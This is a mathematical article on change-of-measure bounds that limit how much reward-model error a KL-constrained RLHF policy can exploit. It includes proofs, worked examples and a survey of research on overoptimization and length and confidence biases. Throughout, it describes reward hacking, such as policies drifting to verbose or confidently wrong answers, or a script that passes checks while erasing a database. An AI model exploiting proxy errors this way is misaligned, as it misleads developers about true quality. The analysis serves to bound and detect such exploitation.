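# Change-of-measure bounds on how much proxy error a KL-limited policy can exploit

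## Proxy error, the reference policy and the KL budget

A change-of-measure bound is an inequality that limits an average under one probability distribution, using facts about a second distribution and a measure of how far apart the two are. Developers train language models to raise a score that stands in for quality. Because the score contains mistakes, training can raise it by steering the model towards outputs that it rates too highly. If the trained model has to stay close to the model it started from, a change-of-measure bound limits how much the score can rise in this way.

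### Policies, rewards and errors

The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt (the text a user submits), and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A policy assigns a probability to every possible response to every prompt, so a language model is a policy.

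The reference policy, π0, is the model before reward optimization, and the tuned policy, π, is the model after it. Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the reference policy as the strong, general model from the previous training stage.

The proxy reward U is the score that training optimizes, usually the output of the reward model. The true reward V is the quantity that U should track, such as how helpful or accurate a response is. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, from 2022, explains why developers need a proxy at all: judging helpfulness or factual accuracy takes careful human checking, which is too slow and costly to repeat for every training sample. For research purposes Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round the difficulty by letting one large "gold" reward model play the part of the humans,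 which made V computable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as the true reward plus an error term. That term is the proxy error:

e = U − V

It is positive when the proxy overrates a response.

A reward model that overrates long or confident answers is a good running example. In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert lists verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without helping more as a typical result of gaming the reward. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) give quite direct evidence for confidence in *One Bias After Another*. They tested five reward models, most of them near the top of a public ranking, on pairs of answers that made the same wrong claim, once flatly and once after an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure". All five significantly favoured the flat version. The hedged version misleads less, so its true reward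 V is at least as high. The flat version therefore has a higher U but no higher V, which means its proxy error is larger. When the hedge came before a correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, had found a similar effect with numerical confidence scores. They attached a high or a low score to identical responses, and the reward models consistently gave more reward to the copy with the high score, whether the response was good or bad.

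The sign of e for a long answer depends on the reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces length bias to the preference data, in which longer responses are overrepresented among those that annotators chose. But when Fein and colleagues padded correct answers to school mathematics problems from about 171 words to about 477, only the oldest of their five reward models favoured the longer versions. Several newer models, trained on data curated to counter length bias, scored the padded answers lower and even ranked concise wrong answers above long correct ones.

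Training can exploit such errors on a large scale. In one run in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm increased the average response of the model Qwen3-8B on a chat benchmark from 1,171 tokens (word fragments) to 2,343. Training with a modified reward improved quality by a comparable or greater amount at 1,178 tokens, which suggests that most of the added length raised the reward but did little for quality. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a laboratory's report on its own language model, states that testing and correcting the reward model before training often failed to prevent length bias during training, so the developers monitored length throughout and recalibrated the reward model when the drift appeared.

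### KL divergence, caps and penalties

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the tuned policy has moved. For a single prompt with a discrete set of responses y, it is

KL(π‖π0) = Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π0(y) )

The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, which is the probability of a response under the tuned policy π divided by its probability under the reference policy π0. The divergence is the average log density ratio over responses that π produces. It is zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if π sometimes gives a response that π0 never gives. With many prompts, the divergence and the expectations E_π and E_π0 also average over the distribution of prompts, which is fixed because training doesn't change the prompts.

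Suppose the reference policy gives a long answer with probability 0.1 and a concise one with probability 0.9, and tuning raises the probability of a long answer to 0.5. The two-outcome formula, which Kakade, in *Hoeffding, Chernoff, Bennet, and Bernstein Bounds*, states for any binary variable, gives

KL(π‖π0) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51

A smaller shift, to a 0.2 probability of a long answer, gives a KL divergence of only 0.04, while a policy that always answers at length has a divergence of 2.30. The divergence also depends on the order of its arguments, so swapping the two policies in the worked example changes it from 0.51 to 0.37.

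These figures are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. OpenAI notes that if a policy draws from π0 until a response falls into a chosen set, its divergence from π0 is minus the natural log of that set's probability. Ten nats are therefore enough to confine a policy to a set of responses that π0 hits about once in 22,000 draws. In OpenAI's 2022 reinforcement-learning runs, on tasks such as summarization, the divergence typically reached about ten nats before the true objective began to fall.

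Language models generate one token at a time, and the divergence between whole responses is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Even an average divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over responses of 500 tokens.

Developers can limit the divergence with a cap or with a penalty. A cap maximises E_π[U] over policies with KL(π‖π0) ≤ K, where K is the KL budget. A penalty maximises

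E_π[U] − β KL(π‖π0)

for some coefficient β above 0. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, presents the penalised form as the standard RLHF step. Its inverse coefficient, 1/β, will reappear as the scale parameter λ.

A cap fixes K in advance, whereas under a penalty the divergence results from training and depends on the rewards. Suppose the proxy reward of a long answer exceeds that of a concise one by Δ. Setting the derivative of the penalised objective to zero shows that the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of a long answer by exp(Δ/β), where β is the penalty coefficient. With β = 1 and Δ = 1, the probability of a long answer rises from 0.10 to 0.23, at a divergence of 0.07 nats. With Δ = 4 instead, it rises to 0.86, at 1.58 nats. Choosing β alone therefore does not guarantee that the divergence stays within a particular budget. Developers often adjust β during training to hold the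 divergence near a target, as Kwa and colleagues note, and the penalty then works much like a cap. A bound stated in terms of K applies in either case, provided that K is at least the divergence reached.

K limits how far the policy can move from the reference, whether or not that movement is harmful. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy raise the divergence without affecting either reward, while well-targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially within a small budget.

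### Exploited error

The exploited error is the rise in expected proxy error from the reference policy to the tuned policy, E_π[e] − E_π0[e]. Because U = V + e for every response, taking expectations under both policies and subtracting gives

E_π[U] − E_π0[U] = (E_π[V] − E_π0[V]) + (E_π[e] − E_π0[e])

The gain in proxy reward equals the gain in true reward plus the exploited error. This identity holds whenever the averages are finite.

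In the earlier example, the policy moved from 10% to 50% long answers. Suppose concise answers have proxy reward U = 1 and true reward V = 1, while long ones have U = 2 and V = 0.5, so the errors are 0 and 1.5. Average proxy reward then rises by 0.4, and a developer who watches only the reward model would think the run had succeeded. But average true reward falls by 0.2, and the exploited error is the difference between the two changes, 0.6.

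Rearranging the identity shows that the gain in true reward equals the gain in proxy reward minus the exploited error. The developer can measure the proxy gain, so an upper limit on the exploited error would give a lower limit on the true gain without anyone having to score the tuned policy's responses by hand. If the exploited error had been known not to exceed 0.3, a proxy gain of 0.4 would have guaranteed a true gain of at least 0.1.

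Error that is constant across responses cancels because both expectations contain it. A reward model that adds 100 points to every response has a large average error, but a policy can't exploit that error. Gao and colleagues shift each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averages zero. After this shift, the gap between proxy and gold scores is the exploited error on the scale of their scores. They interpret the gap as a sign of how far the policy exploits the proxy.

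An error that differs between prompts but is the same for every response to a given prompt also cancels, because the policy does not choose its prompts. Preference data cannot determine these per-prompt constants, because the usual training loss for reward models, which Leng and colleagues write out, depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The policy cannot exploit the constants, only the variation of e among the responses available to it.

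### Why variance is not enough

Variance is the usual measure of variation, but it can hide the errors that matter most. The moment-generating function of a random quantity X is E[exp(λX)], as a function of the number λ. Its derivatives at λ = 0 are the averages of X, X², X³ and so on, hence the name. For positive λ the exponential grows so fast that a rare large value of X can dominate the whole average. Applied to the proxy error, with the mean removed and a logarithm taken, it becomes

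ψ(λ) = log E_π0[exp(λ(e − E_π0[e]))]

The function ψ satisfies ψ(0) = 0. If ψ is finite around zero, it is close to λ²/2 times the variance of e for small λ. For normally distributed error, this is exact at every λ. Kakade calls a variable sub-Gaussian when its ψ stays below λ²σ²/2 for some σ², so its tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable with variance σ².

Suppose that under the reference policy, reward model A has an error of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and reward model B has an error of −0.1 with probability 100/101 and +10 with probability 1/101. Both errors have mean 0 and variance 1.

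| λ | λ²/2 | ψ(λ), model A | ψ(λ), model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.880 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.434 | 5.389 |

At λ = 0.1 the two are hard to tell apart. By λ = 1, ψ for model B is twelve times as large.

To exploit 0.91 units of error in model A, a policy must raise the share of overrated responses from 50% to 95.5%, which takes 0.51 nats. Exploiting the same amount in model B takes 0.15 nats, because the policy needs to raise the share of badly overrated responses from about 1% to just 10%.

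### Disasters as proxy error

The right tail of e, where the error is large and positive, makes a small budget dangerous. Very negative errors matter less, because a policy can gain from them only by avoiding the responses that have them, and that gain cannot exceed what these errors already subtract from the average under π0.

The error e is the proxy reward minus the true reward, so its right tail has two sources. The proxy may be far too high, as when a strange string of tokens triggers an artefact in the reward model, or the true reward may be extremely low while the proxy is ordinary. Suppose a coding assistant's proxy reward always lies between 0 and 1, and one script in a million under the reference policy passes the automatic checks with a score of 0.9 but erases a customer's database, for a true reward of −1,000. That script's error is 1,000.9. Tuning the policy to write such scripts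 one time in a thousand takes a KL divergence of about 0.006 nats. If all other errors are zero, the exploited error is then about 1, as large as the proxy's whole range.

A bounded proxy limits the proxy reward an optimizer can collect, and training would not particularly favor the destructive script, but it would not discourage it either. Kwa and colleagues make a related point about a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit, in a market where returns include rare, very large gains and losses. Clipping the reward to a bounded interval removes the agent's incentive to take those extremes into account, so clipping can itself cause misspecification. An upper bound on e requires a lower bound on V as well as an upper bound on U.

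Given a budget K and a known distribution of e under π0, the problem is to find the largest value of E_π[e] − E_π0[e] over all policies π with KL(π‖π0) ≤ K. These include policies that no training run against U would produce. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality bounds this maximum in terms of K and ψ, provided that ψ(λ) is finite for some λ > 0.

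## The change-of-measure inequality and its proof

Let f be any function that assigns a real number to each response. Then, for every policy π,

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖π0) + log E_π0[exp f]

The right-hand side depends on f only through an average under the reference policy π0, and on the tuned policy only through the KL divergence. A developer who knows how f is distributed under π0 can therefore bound its average under the tuned policy before training that policy.

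### Proof

The proof uses Jensen's inequality. Because the exponential function curves upwards, the average of exp X is at least the exponential of the average of X. For example, if X is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the average of exp X is 4.19, while the exponential of the average is 2.72. Taking logarithms gives log E[exp X] ≥ E[X].

Suppose that KL(π‖π0) is finite, and write out the average under the reference policy:

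E_π0[exp f] = Σ_y π0(y) exp f(y)

Now drop the responses that π never gives. No term is negative, so the sum can't grow. In each remaining term, multiply and divide by π(y):

E_π0[exp f] ≥ Σ_{y: π(y)>0} π(y) × (π0(y)/π(y)) × exp f(y)

This step is the change of measure, because the sum has become an average under π. The fraction π0/π is the reciprocal of the density ratio, which equals exp(−log(π/π0)), so

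E_π0[exp f] ≥ E_π[exp(f − log(π/π0))]

Take logarithms and apply Jensen's inequality with X = f − log(π/π0):

log E_π0[exp f] ≥ E_π[f] − E_π[log(π/π0)] = E_π[f] − KL(π‖π0)

Moving the divergence to the other side completes the proof. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (Austin, 2017) gives another short proof, in which the gap between the two sides is itself a KL divergence. This also shows when equality holds.

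The bound is informative only if π is absolutely continuous with respect to π0, meaning that π never gives a response that has zero probability under π0. Otherwise the divergence is infinite and the inequality holds trivially. A language model that samples from its full output distribution gives every token some probability, so the condition usually holds. It can fail if π0 is a sampler that discards unlikely tokens and the tuned policy uses one of them.

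The exponential moment E_π0[exp f] must also be finite. Some statements of the result, including Austin's, assume that f is bounded, which is more than the proof needs. The weaker condition matters for proxy error because, as Mroueh (2024) points out in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, most reward models end in a linear layer, so nothing in their construction bounds their scores. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) and *On the Injective Norm of Sums of Random Tensors* (2025) both state the formula for unbounded functions with a finite exponential moment.

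### From Gibbs to Donsker and Varadhan

Austin describes the result as essentially a modern, abstract form of a principle due to the physicist J. Willard Gibbs. Gibbs's principle is that, for any distribution over the states of a physical system, the average energy minus the temperature times the entropy is at least a fixed quantity, the free energy. The inequality above reduces to this statement when π0 is uniform and f is minus the energy divided by the temperature. *Partitioning a macroscopic system into independent subsystems* (2017) presents the modern formula as a generalization of the textbook relation between free energy, energy and entropy.

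Austin traces rigorous versions at least as far back as Kullback's work in information theory and Sanov's on large deviations, the study of how fast the probabilities of rare averages shrink. According to *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), Kullback's version covered finite sets, and the general case is due to Donsker and Varadhan, who were studying the long-run behaviour of Markov processes, in which the next step depends only on the present state. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* cites Donsker and Varadhan (1975), *Asymptotic evaluation of certain Markov process expectations for large time. I. II*, for the formula, while *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) dates it to an equation in part four of the same series, Donsker and Varadhan (1983).

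The inequality has two common names, which correspond to two ways of reading it. In the Donsker–Varadhan formula, the two distributions are fixed, and their KL divergence is the largest value of E_π[f] − log E_π0[exp f] over all functions f. In the Gibbs variational principle, f is fixed and π varies. *Variational Representations and Neural Network Estimation of Rényi Divergences* (2020) describes the two as duals. The Gibbs reading suits a bound on exploited error because the error function is given and the tuned policy is unknown.

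### Why the error needs a scale

The obvious choice, f = e, gives E_π[e] ≤ K + log E_π0[exp e]. This bound is correct, but it doesn't scale with the units of reward. The error is measured in reward points, whose size is arbitrary, while the KL divergence is a pure number. Multiplying both U and V by ten doesn't change the ranking of responses or, under a cap, the best policy, so it should multiply a bound on the error by ten.

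Suppose that only three responses to a prompt are possible:

| Response | Probability under π0 | True reward V | Proxy reward U | Error e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and correct | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Long and correct | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Long, confident and wrong | 0.05 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The error is at most 3 and averages 0.4 under π0, so no policy can exploit more than 3 − 0.4 = 2.6. With a KL budget of K = 0.5 and f = e − 0.4, the inequality limits the exploited error to 0.97. If all the rewards are ten times as large, the same calculation gives 23.5, rather than ten times the original bound, 9.7. If they are a tenth as large, it gives 0.50, although no policy could then exploit more than 0.26.

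The remedy is to multiply the error by a positive number λ, the scale parameter, whose unit is one over a reward point. Put f = λ(e − E_π0[e]) into the inequality. The logarithm on the right becomes ψ(λ), and because the divergence is at most K,

λ(E_π[e] − E_π0[e]) ≤ K + ψ(λ)

Dividing by λ leaves the exploited error alone on the left. The result holds for every positive λ, so the smallest right-hand side is also a valid bound:

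exploited error ≤ inf over λ > 0 of (K + ψ(λ))/λ

Here "inf" means the minimum or, if no λ attains it, the value the expression approaches from above. The bound has the same units as the error, so if the errors become ten times as large, the best λ becomes a tenth as large and the bound grows tenfold. Mroueh makes the same substitution with the reward in place of the error.

In the example, with K = 0.5, the bound varies with λ as follows:

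| λ | K/λ | ψ(λ)/λ | Bound on exploited error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.08 | 2.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 1.18 |
| 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.16 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 1.85 | 1.98 |

A small λ makes the KL budget expensive, since K/λ grows without limit as λ approaches zero. A large λ gives more and more weight to the worst error, and the bound climbs towards 2.6, which was obvious from the start. Setting the derivative of (K + ψ(λ))/λ to zero gives the condition for the best λ:

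λψ′(λ) − ψ(λ) = K

Because ψ is convex, the left side never decreases in λ, so a larger budget requires a larger λ. At K = 2 the best λ is about 1.72, and the bound rises to 2.15.

Choosing λ badly loosens the bound but cannot make it false. A developer who knows ψ can measure the divergence after training and then choose λ. The chosen λ need not equal the inverse of the penalty coefficient used in training.

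With many prompts, the same derivation applies to the joint distribution of prompts and responses. Adding a constant to e on each prompt does not change the exploited error, even if the constant differs between prompts. The developer can therefore first subtract e's average under π0 on each prompt, which removes the variation in those averages from ψ.

### One bound for every policy

In the three-response example, a tuned policy P gives the responses with probabilities 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, in the order of the table. Its divergence from π0 is 0.47, and it exploits 0.90 units of error. A second tuned policy, Q, mostly writes long correct answers, with probabilities 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. Its divergence is almost the same, 0.46, but it exploits only 0.45 units. The limit of 0.96 holds for both policies and for any other within the budget, because ψ depends only on the reference policy and the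 error.

This matters because training selects its policy by searching for high proxy reward. Suppose a developer instead certified policies one at a time by sampling their responses, with a test that wrongly passes a bad policy 1% of the time. A union bound adds up these failure probabilities, so for 1,000 candidates the sum exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing unless each test is far stricter. Training searches a practically unlimited number of parameter settings. The change-of-measure bound doesn't require a sum over candidates, and if ψ is known exactly, it has no failure probability.

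Learning theory relies on the same property in PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit how much worse a learned predictor performs on new data than on its training data. The learner starts with one distribution over predictors, the prior, and ends with another, the posterior. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) applies the inequality to λ times the difference between true loss and training loss. This difference is the proxy error if U is minus the training loss and V is minus the true loss. The exponential moment depends on the prior but not the posterior, so a single use of Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, controls it for every posterior at once. *Statistically Optimal Robust Mean and Covariance Estimation for Anisotropic Gaussians* (2023) uses a lemma of this kind instead of covering the space of candidates with a finite grid.

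The bound holds uniformly over policies, but only for a fixed reward model. A developer who recalibrates the reward model during a run, as MiniMax did to stop length bias, changes U and therefore e and ψ, so the bound must be recomputed for the new error.

The bound also holds for any training algorithm, so it must cover the worst policy within the KL limit. For a policy like Q, which uses its divergence to exploit the milder error, the bound is about twice the exploited error.

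### Two guarantees on true reward

Since the true gain is the proxy gain minus the exploited error, the bound gives a guarantee that starts from the proxy:

E_π[V] − E_π0[V] ≥ (E_π[U] − E_π0[U]) − inf over λ > 0 of (K + ψ(λ))/λ

The proxy gain is easy to measure. The function ψ is harder to find because it depends on the true reward, but only for responses from the reference policy, which people can judge before training begins.

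It is also possible to leave out the proxy altogether and take f = λ(E_π0[V] − V). Write ψ_−V for the log moment-generating function of −V under π0. The same two steps then give a direct guarantee:

E_π[V] ≥ E_π0[V] − inf over λ > 0 of (K + ψ_−V(λ))/λ

The true reward can fall below the reference policy's level by no more than the infimum. This holds whatever the developer optimized, even if the reward model was broken or someone replaced it halfway through. The bound depends only on the KL budget and the left tail of V, which describes how often and how badly the reference policy fails. It cannot guarantee an improvement, because the infimum is never negative.

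Research on reward optimization has mostly used the inequality to set ceilings on the gain in true reward. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) applies it directly to the true reward in a model where rewards are normally distributed and the policy chooses a response after seeing preference data. The resulting ceiling holds for every policy within the KL budget, however the developer fits the proxy. Because a normal distribution is symmetric, the same limit applies to losses. Mroueh also derives a ceiling on the true gain of a policy tuned against a proxy, and this ceiling falls when the proxy overrates the responses that a policy tuned on the true reward would favour. These ceilings explain disappointing results, but a developer who wants protection against harm needs a floor. Mroueh's basic inequality for light-tailed rewards already contains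 a direct floor of the kind above, because it bounds the change in both directions.

For policies P and Q, with K = 0.5 in both guarantees, the figures are:

| | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in proxy reward | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Actual change in true reward | −0.25 | 0 |
| Guaranteed change, starting from the proxy | at least −0.31 | at least −0.51 |
| Guaranteed change, directly from V | at least −0.33 | at least −0.33 |

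The proxy-based guarantee is stronger when the proxy gain exceeds the difference between the two infima, here 0.96 − 0.33 = 0.63. Of policies P and Q, only P has a proxy gain that large. The proxy gain would have to exceed 0.96 to guarantee a true improvement, but applying the inequality to U shows that no policy within this budget can raise the proxy reward by more than 0.67. The bound therefore cannot guarantee any improvement with this reward model. If a more accurate model gave the same proxy rewards with errors a tenth as large, the bound on exploited error would be 0.096, and policy P's proxy gain would guarantee a true gain of at least 0.55.

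In less tidy cases, which guarantee is better depends on the tails. Suppose that strange strings of tokens earn enormous proxy rewards, while the true reward never drops far below its average. The error then has a long right tail, which ruins the proxy-based guarantee but leaves the direct one unaffected. If instead the reference policy occasionally fails badly and the reward model scores those failures correctly, the direct guarantee suffers, because the failures give V a long left tail but add nothing to the error. A failure that the proxy misses, such as the script that passes its checks and erases a database, weakens both guarantees, because it lies in the left tail of V and the right tail of e. Both guarantees hold, so a developer who can compute both can use the higher floor.

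## The policy that exploits the most error per unit of KL

The proof of the change-of-measure inequality shows what a policy must do to reach the bound on exploited error. Its main step, Jensen's inequality, loses nothing when the variable inside the exponential is constant. With f = λe, that variable is λe − log(π/π0), so the log density ratio must equal λe plus a constant. Only one policy satisfies this:

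π_λ(y) = π0(y) exp(λe(y)) / E_π0[exp(λe)]

This is the reference policy tilted by the error. Each reward point of error multiplies a response's weight by exp(λ), and the denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1.

### The slack identity

For any policy π, the definition of π_λ gives

log(π/π_λ) = log(π/π0) − λe + log E_π0[exp(λe)]

Average both sides under π. The left side becomes KL(π‖π_λ), and the last term equals ψ(λ) + λE_π0[e], so after rearranging

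E_π[e] − E_π0[e] = (KL(π‖π0) + ψ(λ))/λ − KL(π‖π_λ)/λ

The first term on the right is the bound at scale λ for a policy with this divergence from π0. The second is the slack, the amount by which the policy falls short of that bound. A KL divergence is zero only when the two policies are the same, so only π_λ attains the bound at that λ. A policy whose divergence is below the budget K falls short of the bound for the full budget by a further (K − KL(π‖π0))/λ.

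In the earlier three-response example with K = 0.5, the best λ is about 0.88 and the bound is 0.96. The identity accounts for the whole shortfall of policies P and Q:

| Policy | Probabilities (concise, long and correct, long and wrong) | Exploited error | Lost to unspent budget | Slack, KL(π‖π_λ)/λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_λ | 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
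| Q | 0.25, 0.70, 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.47 |

Almost all of Q's shortfall is slack, because Q lies 0.41 nats away from π_λ.

*Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) uses the same identity in finance. The reference distribution is a bank's best guess about future market conditions, the error is the loss on a portfolio, and K limits how far the true distribution may be from that guess. The largest expected loss over distributions within K of the guess measures the risk of relying on it.

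### Choosing λ to spend the budget

The average error under π_λ exceeds the average under π0 by ψ′(λ). Putting π = π_λ into the identity then gives

KL(π_λ‖π0) = λψ′(λ) − ψ(λ)

For the policy's KL to equal K, λ must make the right side equal to K. The λ that minimises the bound meets the same condition, so π_λ reaches the minimised bound while staying within the KL limit. The right side increases with λ at the rate λψ″(λ), where ψ″(λ) is the variance of e under π_λ, so at most one λ works. Breuer and Csiszár also describe the solution geometrically. In the present notation, the line through (0, −K) tangent to the curve ψ touches it at this λ, and the line's slope is the largest exploited error.

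Sometimes no λ uses the whole budget K. If the error has a maximum that π0 reaches with positive probability, then as λ grows, π_λ approaches, but never reaches, a policy that gives only responses with that error. In the three-response example, this limiting policy always gives the long wrong answer, at a divergence of −log 0.05 ≈ 3.00 nats. For K of 3.00 or more, it is the worst policy. It exploits 2.6 units of error, and a larger K does not increase that amount.

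A less obvious failure occurs when ψ is finite only up to some largest λ. Suppose the error e is always at least 1 and its density under π0 is proportional to exp(−e)/e⁴. The exponential moment is finite up to λ = 1 and infinite beyond it. At λ = 1, the tilted policy π_1 has an error density proportional to 1/e⁴ and exploits 0.23 units of error at a divergence of 0.15 nats. If K = 0.5, tilting further cannot use the remaining 0.35 nats, but a policy can use them by mixing π_1 with a very small share of responses with enormous errors. Such mixtures can come arbitrarily close to the bound of 0.58, but none attains it.

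By the slack identity, any policy within ε of the bound has KL(π‖π_λ) ≤ λε. In this example, the near-worst policies therefore all lie close to π_1, even though π_1 exploits less than half as much error as they do. In *Almost Worst Case Distributions in Multiple Priors Models*, Csiszár and Breuer (2015) prove a more general result for a wide family of divergences, showing that near-worst distributions cluster around one particular function even when no worst-case distribution exists.

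If ψ(λ) is infinite for every λ > 0, the policy π_λ does not exist for any such λ. Breuer and Csiszár show that the loss, which here is the exploited error, can then be arbitrarily large under any positive KL budget.

### Training tilts towards the proxy

Ordinary training doesn't look for error. It maximises the proxy reward, and the same algebra with U in place of e gives its best policy. For a penalty coefficient β,

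E_π[U] − β KL(π‖π0) = β log E_π0[exp(U/β)] − β KL(π‖π′)

where π′ is the reference policy tilted by U with λ = 1/β. Only the last term depends on π, so π′ is the unique maximiser. Under a cap, the best policy is again a tilt by U, with λ set to spend the budget.

Since U = V + e, the proxy-tilted policy gives each response the weight exp(λV) exp(λe), while the worst-case policy π_λ uses only the factor exp(λe). Tilting by the error would favour the script that erases a customer's database above every other response, but tilting by the proxy does not.

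Normal distributions give exact formulas. Suppose that, under π0, V and e are independent and normal with variances σ_V² and σ_e², so that U has variance σ_U² = σ_V² + σ_e². Multiplying a normal density by exp(λx) moves its mean by λ times its variance and leaves the variance unchanged. The proxy tilt therefore raises the average of V by λσ_V² and the average of e by λσ_e², at a divergence of λ²σ_U²/2. Spending exactly K requires λ = √(2K)/σ_U, which gives

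true gain = (σ_V²/σ_U) √(2K)

exploited error = (σ_e²/σ_U) √(2K)

The worst-case policy tilts by e alone and exploits σ_e√(2K). With both variances equal to 1 and K = 2, training raises the true reward by about 1.41 and exploits about 1.41 units of error, while the worst-case policy exploits 2 units and leaves the true reward unchanged. Training raises the proxy by about 2.83, so the guaranteed true gain based on the proxy is at least 2.83 − 2 = 0.83, which is positive but smaller than the actual gain of about 1.41.

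Now let V and e have correlation ρ. The proxy tilt moves the average of any jointly normal variable by λ times its covariance with U, so the true gain becomes

(σ_V² + ρσ_Vσ_e)/σ_U × √(2K), with σ_U² = σ_V² + σ_e² + 2ρσ_Vσ_e

True reward falls when ρ < −σ_V/σ_e. In that case, a response that is one point worse carries on average more than one extra point of error, so worse responses tend to get higher scores. This can happen only if the error varies more than the true reward. With σ_V = 1, σ_e = 2 and K = 2, the worst-case exploited error is 4 for every ρ, and training gives:

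| ρ | Proxy gain | Exploited error | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.29 | 3.78 | 1.51 |
| 0 | 4.47 | 3.58 | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 3.46 | 3.46 | 0 |
| −0.8 | 2.68 | 3.58 | −0.89 |

The exploited error hardly changes from row to row, while the true gain changes sign.

### Why true reward peaks

In the normal model, true reward changes in proportion to λ, so it either rises throughout or falls throughout. Overoptimization, in which true reward first rises and then falls, needs a different explanation. Write E_λ for an average under the proxy-tilted policy with scale λ:

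E_λ[V] = E_π0[V exp(λU)] / E_π0[exp(λU)]

Differentiating the quotient with respect to λ gives

dE_λ[V]/dλ = E_λ[VU] − E_λ[V] E_λ[U]

The right side is the covariance of V and U under the current tilted policy. True reward rises as long as, among the responses the policy now produces, better ones tend to score higher. It peaks where the covariance falls to zero and declines once the covariance is negative. For normal variables the covariance is the same at every λ, so true reward has no peak in that model.

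A variant of the three-response example does have one. In this variant, the reference policy gives a concise correct answer with probability 0.70, a long correct one with probability 0.29 and a long, confident, wrong one with probability 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 3, and their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0.

| λ | KL from π0 | Probabilities | Average U | Average V | Covariance of V and U |
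|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70, 0.29, 0.01 | 1.31 | 1.28 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 1.60 | 1.46 | 0.14 |
| 1.58 | 0.41 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 1.80 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.21, 0.63, 0.16 | 1.95 | 1.47 | −0.14 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 0.07, 0.55, 0.38 | 2.32 | 1.17 | −0.44 |

At first the tilt mostly replaces concise answers with long correct ones, which are better. Later, few concise answers are left to replace, and the share of wrong answers grows fastest. The proxy reward is reliable for the reference policy's responses but not for the tuned policy's.

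*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the same breakdown in a traffic simulation. The base policy imitates human drivers, and the proxy correlates with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. Optimizing the proxy produces cars that stop indefinitely on on-ramps. Human drivers hardly ever do this, and the correlation disappears in such situations. A positive correlation under π0 guarantees only that true reward rises at the start of the tilt.

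*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) uses zero-covariance conditions of this kind to decide how far to optimize. Its algorithm takes pairs of proxy and true scores and solves for the optimization strength at which true reward stops rising, so it needs at least a sample of true rewards.

They also claim that true reward can have at most one turning point whenever it is bounded, which is too strong. Let U be a standard normal variable under π0 and let V = 1 + sin U, which always lies between 0 and 2. The proxy-tilted average is then E_λ[V] = 1 + exp(−1/2) sin λ, which keeps rising and falling as λ grows. Their proof applies a theorem about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with λ. The tilt changes how often each proxy score occurs, but not the average true reward among responses with that score. If this average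 rises with the score up to some point and falls after it, true reward does have at most one peak along the tilt. A developer who stops at the first decline is therefore relying on an assumption about the reward model.

### Two formulas for the gain

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact expression for the gain of the proxy-tilted policy π′. Its log density ratio against π0 is U/β minus a constant. Averaging this under π′ and then under π0, and subtracting, removes the constant:

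E_π′[U] − E_π0[U] = β (KL(π′‖π0) + KL(π0‖π′))

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the KL divergences in both directions. For the tilt by error, the reverse divergence KL(π0‖π_λ) is exactly ψ(λ), so when the forward divergence KL(π_λ‖π0) is K, the exploited error is (K + ψ(λ))/λ. This is the change-of-measure bound at the point where equality holds.

Their second identity uses only averages under the reference policy. For any function f of the response,

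E_π′[f] − E_π0[f] = Cov_π0(f, exp(U/β)/E_π0[exp(U/β)])

The second argument of the covariance is the density ratio of π′, whose average under π0 is 1. Setting f = V gives the true gain, and setting f = e gives the exploited error. Both can in principle be computed before training, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues build estimators on this basis. The derivative formula also contains a covariance, but it is between V and the proxy itself and is taken under the policy at each stage of the tilt.

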